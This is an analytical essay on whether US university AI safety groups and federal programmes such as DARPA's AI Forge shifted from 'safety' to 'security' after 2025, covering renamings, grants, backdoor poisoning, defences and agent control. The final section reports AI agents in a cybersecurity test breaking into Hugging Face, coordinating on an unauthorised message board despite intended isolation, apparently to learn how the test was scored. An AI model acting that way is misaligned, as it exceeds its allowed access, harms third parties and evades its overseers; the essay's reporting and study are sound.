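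The 200-group example also treats every group as one of two types, and the German toxicologist wouldn't fit either. For groups like that, a renaming can at most suggest that incentives mattered more than one had assumed, not show that the conviction was fake.

### Records that could tell the views apart

It is easiest to start with archived copies of a group's home page. Their dates can show whether the group changed its name before or after a policy announcement, and can often place the change to within a few months. But a university press office may have written the page, and we can learn little about the group's experiments from a new heading.

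Paired grant abstracts, like those from NIH, are better evidence, but they can mislead anyone who only counts words. Xie and colleagues looked at continuing projects that NIH's software had classed as minority health research in 2024. A year later, 99.4% of the projects whose summaries stayed the same were still in that category, compared with only 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population, although the projects kept their funding. Someone who counted federal grants containing "AI safety" in 2024 and again in 2026 could similarly report a collapse in research when only the descriptions had changed.

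Xie and colleagues checked the summaries against records that the 2025 review did not govern, such as registers of whom a clinical trial enrolled. For a robustness group, the closest equivalents are probably the code, datasets and benchmarks behind its papers. If a project's abstract replaces "safety" with "security" while its papers test the same classifiers on the same distorted images, only the description has changed. But the check takes time to become useful. Reviewers looked at 50 of the NIH projects that had lost both the population's name and the category, and found no usable evidence from 2025 or 2026 for 27 of them.

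Publications are usually a better guide to research than proposals are. *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues, 2023) compared descriptions of EU-funded health projects with the resulting papers. The descriptions moved markedly toward public health, diagnosis and health systems, as the funder wanted, but the papers moved less, and basic biomedical research remained central to them.

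Word counts are unreliable even in papers. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) examines computer science papers by researchers at Chinese institutions before and after a 2018 policy change. Use of "agriculture" rose by 1,580% in these papers, compared with 289% worldwide, which might suggest that researchers were stressing civilian uses. But "adversarial" also rose, by 435%, in an area where Chinese research was growing fast, and the paper leaves open whether the substance of the research changed. In the study by Rohner and colleagues, a simple count of papers with flagged words showed no relative drop at the more exposed universities. The drop appeared only once they accounted for how each word was used. A count of "safety" in AI papers would also need to account for usage, since the word appears in many engineering papers unrelated to the first relabeling.

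The most convincing study would follow the same groups through both changes of name and compare those that rely heavily on federal money with those that don't. Rohner and colleagues also used British researchers as a comparison, but British researchers would be a poor comparison for AI, because Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name before the United States did.

The best evidence about the first relabeling would be records made at the time. If a group started publishing on alignment in 2021 and adopted the name "safety" a year later without any new grant, the change is hard to call opportunism, whatever the group did in 2025. If the group instead adopted the name in the same month it received a philanthropic award, and its papers stayed the same, the incentive view looks much stronger, even if the group still calls its work "safety" today.

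## Which university groups changed their names and which did not

Nobody seems to have tracked a set of university groups through both name changes, or even counted how many replaced "safety" with "security". The closest count covers student groups. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) found AI safety groups at 37 of the top 100 US universities and listed New York University, Johns Hopkins and Duke among those without one. They were looking for campuses where they could help students start groups, so they had no reason to record whether existing groups had changed their names.

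The remaining evidence is individual cases, which can't show what share of groups changed their names. Six of the groups described below have used "safety" in their names, and one of them, a student group at the University of Virginia, has apparently replaced the word. Even if the six were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of all such groups that changed would run from under 1% to about 64%. They aren't a random sample, since they all have websites or press coverage that outsiders can check, which favours groups that are doing well and would leave out any that quietly dissolved in 2025.

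The table gives the names of eight groups before and after the policy shift. Only Auburn gave reasons for a change.

| University | Kind of group | Name in 2024 | Latest name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Student group | None (founded 2025) | Virginia AI Security Initiative, with "Safety" still in the site's description (September 2026) |
| Georgia Tech | Student group | AI Safety Initiative | Same (April 2026) |
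| Stanford | Faculty centre | Center for AI Safety | Same (October 2026) |
| Berkeley | Faculty centre | Center for Human-Compatible AI | Same (June 2026) |
| Berkeley | Programme in a cybersecurity centre | AI Security Initiative | Same |
| Carnegie Mellon | Centre run with NIST | AI Measurement Science & Engineering | Same (2025) |
| Auburn | Faculty centre | Auburn Cyber Research Center | Center for Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Engineering (since January 2025) |
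| George Mason and two partners | Faculty centre | Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI (planned) | Same (founded April 2025) |

### One word at Virginia

In September 2026, the heading on the Virginia students' website was "Virginia AI Security Initiative". The hidden description in the page's code, which search engines can display, still had "Virginia AI Safety Initiative". The group was also inviting students to an AI Safety Hackathon in October, where teams could work on a question about interpretability, safety or cybersecurity. Both names shorten to VAISI, so the group could change its name and keep its web address.

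The description suggests that "Safety" came first, because people who rewrite a website often forget to update that line. But the group gives no date or reason for a change. Its founder, Jason Chin, also co-wrote the July 2026 post containing the count of student groups. In a forum profile, Chin describes founding the "Virginia AI Security Initiative" as a final-year student at the university. Chin may have used the current name for a group that was founded under the other one, or the group may have used both names from the beginning.

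Either way, the group formed too late to help explain the first relabeling. Chin first came across AI safety in the summer of 2025, and the earliest event on the group's site is a talk that October. If the students did originally use "Safety" in the name, they chose the word after it had fallen out of favour in Washington.

Chin still uses the word "safety" for other work. In July 2026, Chin and Rodskog announced the AI Safety Seeding Initiative. Their list of priority campuses without a group omits Virginia, so they presumably count the Virginia group as an AI safety group despite the "Security" in its heading. The Virginia students also still use "safety" for their own events, such as the "AI Safety and Alignment Evaluations" track they sponsored at a campus hackathon in March 2026. The group's calendar shows no sign that its activities changed with the heading.

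### Student groups that kept "safety"

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative has kept its name, although it could have changed "Safety" to "Security" without changing its abbreviation, AISI. Gaurav Sett, then a student, founded the group in 2022. Its organisers used the name in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, their account of the 2024–25 academic year, and Georgia Tech used it in a profile of the group in April 2026. By then, more than 70 students a semester were joining its fellowship, a six-week programme of weekly discussions, and members had published 13 papers at leading conferences in two years.

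Some of this work is security research by almost any definition. Members have demonstrated the security risks of language models on Capitol Hill, and their papers cover AI security as well as algorithmic transparency. Some former members now work at Britain's AI Security Institute. The group could have cited all of this to justify calling itself a security group but did not, so doing security work evidently doesn't require a group to adopt the label.

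A group may keep its name without anyone having thought about it, though. The names of new groups are more informative because their founders have to choose them. Students at UC San Diego registered a group called AI Alignment in September 2025, three months after the word "safety" was removed from the US institute's name. Their stated purpose was to reduce AI risks by building "the AI safety community" on campus (UC San Diego, 2025).

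An AI safety group at the University of Pennsylvania was active until late 2024 and then lapsed. In August 2026, Hazem and galchen2 (2026) announced in *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!* that two students about to enter their second year were reviving it. The students kept the name "AI Safety", although it would have been a convenient time to change it, since they were still trying to regain access to the old group's email account.

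"Alignment" is a common alternative that avoids the choice between "safety" and "security". Students founded Yale AI Alignment in 2024. Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms* reported that the group had admitted 25 students to its safety fellowship after receiving far more applications. Chin and Rodskog present MIT AI Alignment as one of several models for other groups. The Michigan AI Safety Initiative has "safety" in its name and describes its focus as preventing catastrophes, which is the narrower use of the term that Harding and Kirk-Giannini found among many researchers.

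Many of these groups have a financial reason to keep the word "safety". Open Philanthropy used to pay student organisers directly. In July 2025 it handed this support to Kairos, a smaller organisation whose new fellowship offered money and mentorship to "AI safety student groups" (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*). The Pennsylvania students were about to start that fellowship, and Kairos also funds the Seeding Initiative. The main private funder of student groups thus kept the word, and groups that still use it may do so as much for funding as out of conviction.

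Student groups also choose names to attract members. *Branding AI Safety Groups*, a guide for organisers, mentions a big jump in applications to groups that rebranded from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to AI safety. The guide says that most of its advice is based on anecdotes and marketing know-how, and that branding shouldn't involve deception. One reader suspected the practice was like selling the same toothpaste in two tubes, one for white teeth and the other for fresh breath.

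Robustness laboratories used older names for their technical research before they adopted the term "AI safety", so the student groups' continued use of the term is poor evidence of why the laboratories adopted it.

### Faculty centres with a broad view of safety

Stanford's Center for AI Safety held an "AI Safety Annual Meeting" in 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to its *News & Events*. The programme in the center's *SAFE Annual Meeting 2026* covers almost everything people have meant by "safety". The opening speaker, co-director Mykel Kochenderfer, did research that contributed to the international standard for preventing aircraft collisions. Tina Hernandez-Boussard of Stanford's medical school works on measuring and reducing bias in healthcare algorithms. Hamed Hassani of the University of Pennsylvania was due to speak about attacks distributed among AI agents and about "stateful" defences,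 which detect attacks by tracking earlier activity.

Two other talks had "safety" in their titles alongside "security" or "secure". The centre could evidently add security to its programme without changing its name. A centre named for security might find it harder to add safety topics, because an expert on biased medical software would have less reason to attend a meeting on AI security.

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which opened in 2016, has never had "safety" or "security" in its name. It held its tenth annual workshop in June 2026 for about 250 people. In its call for posters, the center asked for work "on AI safety" and suggested 15 topics, including value alignment, ethics, formal verification and the effects of AI on society (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2026). None of the topics mentioned security or attacks.

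The centre has relied heavily on philanthropy. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* records more than $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022, and about $900,000 from two other philanthropic funds. The centre used "safety" to describe its subject but didn't put the word in its name, even though its largest known backer was one of the main supporters of AI safety.

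### Security names that came before the policy

Most of the security names in this sample are older than the second Trump administration. Of the groups described here that had "security" in their names in 2026, only one was following federal policy in using the word.

The oldest of these programmes is the AI Security Initiative, which UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity started in about 2018. The centre's *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report* describes the programme's purpose as developing standards for the "safe, responsible" use of AI. Its researchers have written a taxonomy of trustworthiness and a guide to managing the risks of general-purpose AI models. The programme still had the same name when it launched a similar guide for AI agents, according to Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*.

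Much of this is safety research in the broad sense. The programme probably has "security" in its name because it belongs to a cybersecurity centre, though the centre doesn't give a reason. Like the Center for Human-Compatible AI, also at Berkeley, it has had substantial private money, including from donors with an interest in AI risk. The Hewlett Foundation made the cybersecurity centre's founding gift, and the centre's donors in 2023 included Google and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The two centres nevertheless used different words for overlapping work.

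Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which does research for the Defense Department, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in late 2023. Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon Software Engineering Institute Forms AI Security Incident Response Team* (2023) reported that the institute had noted serious safety risks from both "improper use" and "deliberate misuse" of AI. Under the Ohio State definitions, a security team would handle only deliberate misuse. The University of Virginia, where the student group is based, opened its National Security Data and Policy Institute in 2024.

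Auburn University's cyber centre already focused on security, and its old name never included "safety". According to the university's *Auburn Cyber Research Center*, it became the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Engineering on January 1, 2025, 19 days before Trump's inauguration. The university didn't announce the change until March 20, so readers relying on the press release's date could wrongly place it after the policy shift.

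McAdory (2025), in *New Auburn Engineering research center combines expertise in artificial intelligence, cybersecurity*, quotes two explanations for the centre's new name. Daniel Tauritz, the former interim director, said the centre had increasingly combined AI and cybersecurity in its work over four years, which made the new name "the logical next step". He also thought the centre was well placed to meet national security needs. Gerry Dozier, the new director, said the name reflected the department's two strengths.

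Dozier divides the combined field into three parts:

- SecureAI, which protects AI systems from attack;
- CyberAI, which uses AI for cybersecurity;
- SecureCyberAI, which aims to protect AI systems with defences that repair themselves and adapt as attacks change.

Most robustness groups would recognise SecureAI as their own subject. CyberAI is closer to what a cyber centre would have done anyway, and Gekker and colleagues also include it in their wide definition of AI security. Auburn's change therefore looks like growth into a new subject, which fits both its timing and Tauritz's explanation. Some caution is still reasonable, because Tauritz gave the explanation after the change and Dozier openly wanted the centre to win long-term outside funding.

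### The George Mason centre

George Mason University is the easiest case to misread, because it appears to have followed Washington from "safety" to "security". In the university's *Mason selected for participation in Department of Commerce consortium* (2024), Amarda Shehu, then an associate vice president for research, welcomed the university's entry into the AI Safety Institute Consortium. In April 2025, three months after Trump returned to office, the university opened the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, with Shehu as deputy director.

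The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI already had its name before the policy changed. George Mason's partners in the centre are the University of Arkansas and the University of North Dakota, and in 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Arkansas $20,000 to help plan it. The University of Arkansas' *NSF Awards Funding for Center for Infrastructure Security* uses the full name, and its *Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI Holds Planning Meeting* gives the year of the grant. The plan grew out of an earlier George Mason centre in an NSF programme that brings universities and companies together.

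The new centre was meant to join the same programme, but NSF paused funding for new centres. George Mason University's *Grit powers George Mason’s Center for Infrastructure Security* (2026) describes how the organisers continued without that funding. More than 65 people from government agencies, national laboratories and industry attended the early planning meetings. Although the centre has "security" in its name, it studies ordinary equipment failures as well as deliberate attacks. Its research includes using AI to detect attacks, and predictive maintenance, which means working out when equipment is likely to fail.

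The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI responded to policy by changing its description of itself, which a comparison of names alone would miss. Its website now states that the centre's mission "aligns closely" with national research priorities, and cites a White House memo on research budgets from September 23, 2025. The memo stressed making AI systems more robust and secure, and protecting critical sectors. It came out five months after the centre opened, so the centre must have added that paragraph later.

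George Mason also has a 23-member student AI Safety and Governance Club. Students who want to discuss advanced AI and professors who want to protect power grids evidently use different terms for their interests, though they are under the same administration.

### Student groups, laboratories and centres

Most of the federally funded centres in this sample did not use "safety" in their names, even before 2025. In September 2024, NIST, which then housed the AI Safety Institute, gave Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a joint centre on "AI Measurement Science & Engineering" (AIMSEC), a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". The centre still used that name for work published in 2025, including a paper on what people who test generative AI could learn from people who test computer networks by attacking them.

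The University of Maryland's TRAILS institute, which began in 2023 with $20 million from NSF and NIST, used the older word "trustworthy" rather than "safety". It still joined the government's safety consortium the following year, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD joins national consortium dedicated to improving AI trustworthiness and safety*.

Laboratories also often have names that reveal little about their subject. Newswise's *Information and Intelligence Group announces participation in Department of Commerce consortium* reported that the University of Illinois group joined the consortium in February 2024. The group's name did not include "safety", so there was no such word to remove a year later. For such laboratories, the second relabeling would have to appear in descriptions of projects, papers and gifts.

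One recent gift to a laboratory went against the trend. Mace AI, a Miami company that tests its customers' AI agents by attacking them as a hacker would, is paying for a doctoral student at the University of Virginia's Aikyam Lab in 2026–27. UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* describes Mace as an AI security company but lists the student's subjects as interpretability, explainability, safety and trustworthiness. Chirag Agarwal, who runs the laboratory, called the fellowship recognition of the university's work in "AI safety and alignment". Neither description of the research mentions security, which suggests that the laboratory was not trying to match its funder's vocabulary. Mace may not mind, since it could use research on how agents make decisions whatever the university calls it.

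Groups differ in how much they would lose by changing their names. Centres have partners, donors and sometimes an annual meeting that people know by name, while student groups mainly risk losing a funder that pays specifically for AI safety.

If the incentive view is right, federally supported groups should have changed their names most often. In this sample, none of them clearly did so after January 2025. Students, who more often seek private funding, made the one apparent switch from "safety" to "security". This is only slight evidence against the view, because most of the federally supported centres did not have "safety" in their names to begin with.

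## Whether federally funded research changed along with its name

Funding calls and awards are a better guide to a centre's research than its name, because a centre can keep its name while its grants change what its researchers study. The most detailed federal case is AI Forge, the university programme that DARPA, NSF and CAISI launched in June 2026. Its sponsors published a list of problems they want universities to solve. The list does not use the word "safety", but safety researchers would recognise most of the problems on it.

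### From one sentence to 15 challenges

The AI Forge programme began as a sentence on page 9 of the AI Action Plan. In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials to agree on what the programme should study. The resulting report, *AI Forge*, also draws on conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan. Universities are supposed to do the research, but DARPA lists none among the workshop's participants.

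The report contains 15 challenges, five each on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the launch announcement of June 1, argues that private industry neglects such problems because solving them has no immediate commercial use. This is more plausible for connecting AI to old military systems than for interpretability, which some AI companies study themselves.

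DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from the same day, described projects costing $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. DARPA expected to make "several" awards annually. Universities had three weeks to reply, and each could send only one response, authorised by a senior official such as the vice president for research. DARPA received nearly 130 responses and took them as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand". But replying committed a university to very little, so the number is better evidence of interest in the money than of interest in military AI work.

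There is no public sign yet that any of them has received it. The first round had closed by late August 2026, according to *AI Forge Research Forum*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. At that time, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. DARPA names no winners on its programme page either. AI Forge is therefore evidence of what the government wants to fund, but not yet of what researchers do with the money.

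In the first round, each university could propose only one project, costing at most $1.5 million including overheads. If DARPA funded eight projects at that maximum, it would spend $12 million, and about one in 16 of the listed institutions would receive funding. The others could revise their ideas for later rounds, due about every six months. The programme could therefore influence how researchers describe their work at far more universities than it funds.

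The time limit also favours work already under way, since a professor who has to show results in 12 months will probably propose something the laboratory can already do. At least in the first rounds, professors are therefore more likely to describe old work in new terms than to take up a new subject.

The rules could have a larger effect on who does the research. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part, even as technical leads, but they need approval before teams present their proposals. Many American computer science laboratories depend on foreign doctoral students, so a professor might leave out some who would have joined the project under an ordinary research grant. But DARPA treats the work as fundamental research and expects teams to release what they build under permissive open-source licences.

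### Alignment problems with a military purpose

The words "safety", "fairness" and "bias" do not appear in the AI Forge report. "Unsafe" appears once, about an agent's use of tools. The programme's manager did use "safety" in his slides for a conference in August. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) lists "Brittle safety filters fail under stress" as a weakness of commercial AI that AI Forge should remedy.

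DARPA kept much more of the alignment vocabulary. The table compares some of the report's terms with the safety agendas of 2016 and 2021.

| Term in the AI Forge report | What it means | Earlier counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Goal misspecification | Training rewards something other than what people wanted | The 2016 cleaning robot that switches off its vision so that it sees no mess |
| Goal misgeneralization | Behaviour that worked in training goes wrong in a new situation | Close to distributional shift, also from 2016 |
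| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI when people can't check all its work | A 2016 problem of the same name |
| Internal misalignment | An agent's learned goals differ from what its operator wants | Alignment, the third problem in the 2021 agenda |
| Rare but catastrophic failures | Failures that average scores conceal | The "Black Swan" events of 2021 |

DARPA uses the term "goal misgeneralization" more loosely than alignment researchers do. It describes a learned capability that fails in a new situation, whereas alignment researchers usually mean that the capability still works but serves the wrong goal. Suppose a robot trains in offices where everything on the floor is rubbish, and then works in a house with toys on the floor. If it can't pick up the toys, its capability has failed, but if it picks them all up and throws them away, it has misgeneralized its goal. The second failure is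 harder to notice in testing because the robot looks competent. DARPA's wording covers both, so a group that has only studied capability failures could apply without changing its experiments.

Only the five challenges on adversarial robustness assume an outside attacker. Under the Ohio State definitions, which reserve "security" for deliberate attacks, most of the other ten are safety research. Gekker and colleagues, who include the containment of untrusted agents in AI security, would count at least one more as security. Even under their definition, the programme funds a good deal of work that doesn't involve an attack.

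The interpretability challenges are the clearest example. DARPA complains that many current methods show only that a feature of a model was correlated with a decision, and it wants methods that identify causes. Suppose one component of an image model is active for 90 of the 100 pictures that the model labels "truck", which is a correlation. A researcher would test for a cause in the same way whether the trucks were military or civilian, by switching the component off and running the same pictures again. If the model still labels 95 of them "truck", the component had little effect on the label. If it labels only 10 "truck", the component probably matters, although switching it off may also have damaged something else.

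Another interpretability challenge concerns AI agents that fail after a long series of steps. The cause may be an instruction much earlier in the series, and DARPA wants ways to find it without access to the model's internals. The control challenges are about keeping agents within limits that people set, and producing evidence that they stay there. DARPA tells researchers to assume that an agent may not be trustworthy, partly because it may have learned goals its operator did not intend.

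The robustness challenges look most like what university groups have done since the days of spam filters. DARPA says that a small number of manipulated training files can plant a backdoor in a model, and that this number stays constant however much data the developer uses. If 200 files are enough, they make up 0.02% of a million files but only 0.00002% of a billion. DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee that data on this scale are clean, and asks for ways to limit the effects of bad data.

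One way to do this is to split the data into 1,000 parts, train a separate model on each, and use the most common answer. A planted file can then affect only the model trained on its part. If 700 models classify an image as "stop sign" and 300 as "speed limit", an attacker needs at least 200 planted files to produce even a tie. But each model will be less accurate because it learns from only a thousandth of the data. The guarantee also applies to files mislabelled by accident, so research on this problem can help with safety even when the grant is for security.

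But the military purpose does change some of the research questions. One challenge concerns models that keep learning while in use, from data that an enemy may be able to influence. DARPA's position is that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks". A safety researcher might have wanted to study whether to deploy such a model at all, but a team funded by AI Forge is to assume that it should be deployed and make it harder to corrupt.

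The report is also mostly about people who operate, certify or study AI systems. It hardly mentions the people those systems affect, apart from a reference to individual privacy. A system that picks out armed people in video might wrongly flag 2% of unarmed people overall, but 1% in a group that makes up four-fifths of the population and 6% in the rest. An AI Forge team could investigate why the errors occur, but none of the 15 challenges calls for error rates by group. At the end of the report, DARPA hopes for AI whose performance is "aligned with our national security interests". A system could meet that standard, and do exactly what its operator wants, while treating some of the people it observes much worse than others.

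The research agenda of Schmidt Sciences, the private philanthropy that supported the Ohio State paper, describes AI systems that do well on their training measures "yet diverge from intent when conditions change". This is nearly the same technical problem as in DARPA's passage on goal misgeneralization, without the military purpose. But Schmidt Sciences also asks what it means for a model to be misaligned and how misaligned current models are. A researcher could propose much the same experiment to either funder, but would find it easier to justify a general study of misalignment to Schmidt Sciences.

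Some people in the alignment field were pleased with AI Forge. *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, reprinted Marge's letter inviting universities to respond. The post called the project "a crucial step" toward getting alignment research into government and military systems, and did not object to the missing word or the new customer. One post can't show what the whole field thought, and researchers who worry about military uses of AI may have felt differently. Still, it is evidence that a security agenda doesn't necessarily shut alignment researchers out.

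It also complicates the view that researchers adapt their language to funders, because here the funder had adopted much of the researchers' language. The eight companies at the workshop may have contributed to this, since several leading AI companies employ alignment researchers, but DARPA has not published who suggested which challenge.

### Colorado's 250 words

The University of Colorado Boulder asked its faculty to relate their existing research to a funder's terms. In CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026), the research office requested material by June 16, 15 days after the launch, so that staff could combine it into a single university response. The office repeated DARPA's definitions of interpretability, control and adversarial robustness almost word for word, and asked each researcher which of the three their work supported. Researchers had at most 250 words to describe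 their achievements, including grants, publications and any partnerships with industry, government or defence contractors.

Suppose a professor had spent five years studying medical models that fail at unfamiliar hospitals, and had called this work "AI safety" in 2023. The form had no category for safety, but the professor could reasonably and honestly choose control, because DARPA includes failures in new situations there, or interpretability, if some of the papers explained why the models failed. Neither choice would require a new experiment, because the office asked about past work.

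DARPA also asked universities to rank the three areas by interest and explain the ranking, describe their links with defence contractors, and state whether they could support classified research. A university could answer the first question by regrouping its existing publications, but it couldn't form a defence partnership in three weeks. If the answers influence later awards, robustness groups at universities with defence ties may get funding ahead of better groups elsewhere. However, GovSignals says a university can enrol without an existing federal contract.

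Colorado is now on the list of 129 institutions, as are six of the seven lead universities whose groups' names were compared earlier (Stanford is the exception). Georgia Tech's students kept the name "AI Safety Initiative" at a university that had signed up for a national security programme. But universities join as a whole, so the list can't show which laboratories were interested.

The responses would be valuable evidence. A researcher could compare Colorado's 250-word summaries with the abstracts of the original grants to see which words had changed, as Xie and colleagues did with medical grants. DARPA has said it will share the responses with the programme's participants but not with the public, so this comparison is possible only if universities release their own copies.

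### Smaller awards from NSF and DARPA

Individual awards show a similar mixture of new names and older subjects. In September 2025, NSF gave the National Academy of Sciences $250,000 to hold a workshop and write a research agenda for AI security. The abstract for the award, made under NSF's EAGER scheme for early exploratory work, calls AI security an "emerging discipline", although people were already attacking spam filters in 2004. It covers threats to AI systems and also "the risks that arise from their use", which could include much of safety research. The grant was due to end in August 2026, and the academy's recommendations may affect later NSF calls more than its size suggests.

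An Illinois project called VERITAS is closer to security in the usual sense. NSF is paying $896,000 for it over three years through a programme on cybersecurity for research computing, according to the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *NSF backs new effort to secure scientific AI*. The project's leader, Anita Nikolich, worries about poisoned datasets and about backdoored models that scientists download from public collections. A virus scanner won't flag such a model, and the model's answers may look plausible. The project will pay for an engineer at the university's supercomputing centre to check selected AI projects before scientists run them, and will train students to find tampered data and models.

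VERITAS stands for "VERified Infrastructure for Trustworthy AI in Science", so this cybersecurity grant still uses the older word "trustworthy". The project will also use model cards, short documents that describe where a model came from, what it is for and where it fails. Model cards began in research on fairness and transparency, partly as a way to report how well a model works for different groups of people. Illinois plans to use them mainly to trace problems and reproduce results. A method can evidently stay in use after its main purpose changes, and a count of security grants would not show this grant's link to the earlier research.

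DARPA's $1.8 million award to the University of Maryland and New York University is the largest of these and the least like its funder's usual vocabulary. TRAILS, the Maryland institute to which two of the three lead researchers belong, announced that the team would study three properties of language models:

- consistency, meaning that a model gives stable answers when somebody rephrases a question slightly;
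- generalisation to tasks and data outside its training;
- adversarial robustness, including defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks.

Only the last of these needs an attacker. Soheil Feizi of Maryland described the goal as a "certifiable safety net" and said that researchers must keep AI "stable, fair and secure". He mentioned safety and fairness even though a defence agency funds the work, but the team does not plan to measure fairness. The announcement is undated, so it is poor evidence of what changed after January 2025.

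The three awards total about $2.9 million, slightly less than DARPA said a single AI Forge project might cost. These examples can't show how NSF and DARPA divided their whole budgets.

In July 2026, NSF also announced the first awards under the CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service, an expansion of a long-running cybersecurity scholarship. Universities are to teach students to use AI for cyber defence and to build AI systems that withstand attack. Some students who learn to call the subject security may later join robustness laboratories, so the programme could affect the names of research groups more than one or two grants would. But NSF added AI to an existing cybersecurity programme, so the awards don't show that it took money from AI safety research.

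A better comparison is between AI Forge and NSF's 2023 programme on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which left research on attacks to DARPA. Three years later, AI Forge funds research on both accidents and attacks, and NSF describes it as a national security programme. A robustness group that studies both would once have had to divide its work between NSF and DARPA. It can now propose either kind of work to AI Forge, but it has to explain to defence and intelligence officials why accidents matter to them.

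### Topics that continued, appeared and shrank

Research on adversarial attacks, interpretability and failures on unfamiliar data continued to attract federal support after 2025. DARPA was already interested in these topics before the policy shift. Its *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* reports that the agency has spent more than $2 billion on AI since 2018, and describes work on explanation and assurance and a newer initiative focused on "trustworthiness". A laboratory that took DARPA money for explainable AI before the shift and applies for AI Forge money now may have changed its vocabulary twice while still studying the same subject.

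Interpretability is still considered safety research when the funding isn't federal, as with the Mace fellowship at the UVA School of Data Science. UVA is also on the list of AI Forge, which treats interpretability as a national security priority.

The new topics mostly concern AI agents. DARPA wants ways to contain them, to identify the parts of a system that other AI systems wrote, and to judge scientific results that human experts can't easily check. Few people had reason to study these problems in 2021, when agents could do much less. These topics would probably have entered safety research under any administration, so their inclusion under a security heading is weak evidence that the change of name led to them.

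People outside government had been making a similar case before the Action Plan came out. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a proposal published a week after CAISI got its name, called for research on unexpected AI behaviour and on a world with many advanced agents. It argued that American AI would sell better abroad if people could rely on it. Much of this research could have appeared in a safety agenda, but with a different justification.

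DARPA has since added AI assurance as a fourth area for the second round of AI Forge and replaced the 15 challenges with nine, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. The new area covers how to check scientific results that exceed human expertise, which the first report had put under interpretability, and how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. A new control challenge concerns AI that does research and development on its own. Robustness went from five challenges to two, and poisoned training data no longer has its own challenge.

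Two of the nine new challenges (22%) are in the area that assumes an attacker, compared with five of the original 15 (33%), even though the programme exists for national security. This doesn't mean that DARPA will spend a smaller share on attacks, because it could make more awards in that area or choose more expensive projects. But if a focus on "security" were steadily displacing research on accidents and misalignment, one would expect the share of challenges in that area to rise.

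The change to "super intelligence" has so far affected research topics even less. GovSignals uses CAISI's new name, CAISSI, and spells out "Super Intelligence", but the list below the name starts with "AI Interpretability" and "AI Control". NSF now calls itself a major funder of "SI research". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists essentially the same six tasks that Lutnick announced in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

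Fairness is the clearest candidate for a topic that shrank. It is missing from the AI Forge report, and NIST had already removed it from the skills it wanted in its consortium. But the Action Plan had called only for interpretability, control and robustness, so the omission shows that fairness gained nothing from this programme, not that NSF stopped funding it elsewhere. Misinformation is also missing from the report, although one of NIST's consortium groups was still working on it in 2026.

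New awards are a poor way to measure a decline, because they don't include cancelled projects. The cuts Higher Ed Dive reported don't help either, because they concerned diversity, not AI safety. To find out how much safety research NSF dropped, someone would have to follow each of its pre-2025 awards and record whether NSF cancelled it, let it expire or continued it under another description. The list would have to include robustness projects that never used the word "safety", since those were the most likely to escape attention and survive.

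## Whether policy or AI incidents moved universities toward security

Universities may have turned to security because AI had become a security problem, regardless of how the federal government described it. Between April and December 2026, AI models found serious flaws in widely used software, broke into another company's systems and defeated a government test network designed to be difficult. A computer science department could add a course on AI security after reading about these events in the news, without reading a federal funding call.

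This explanation resembles the view that robustness work was always security research, since the new name is accurate under both. But under this explanation, circumstances changed along with the name, so a group could have had good reasons to move to security even if its older work was about accidents.

### Three events in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model and gave it only to selected partners, so they could fix their software before others had similar tools. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) named Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco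 among the partners.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

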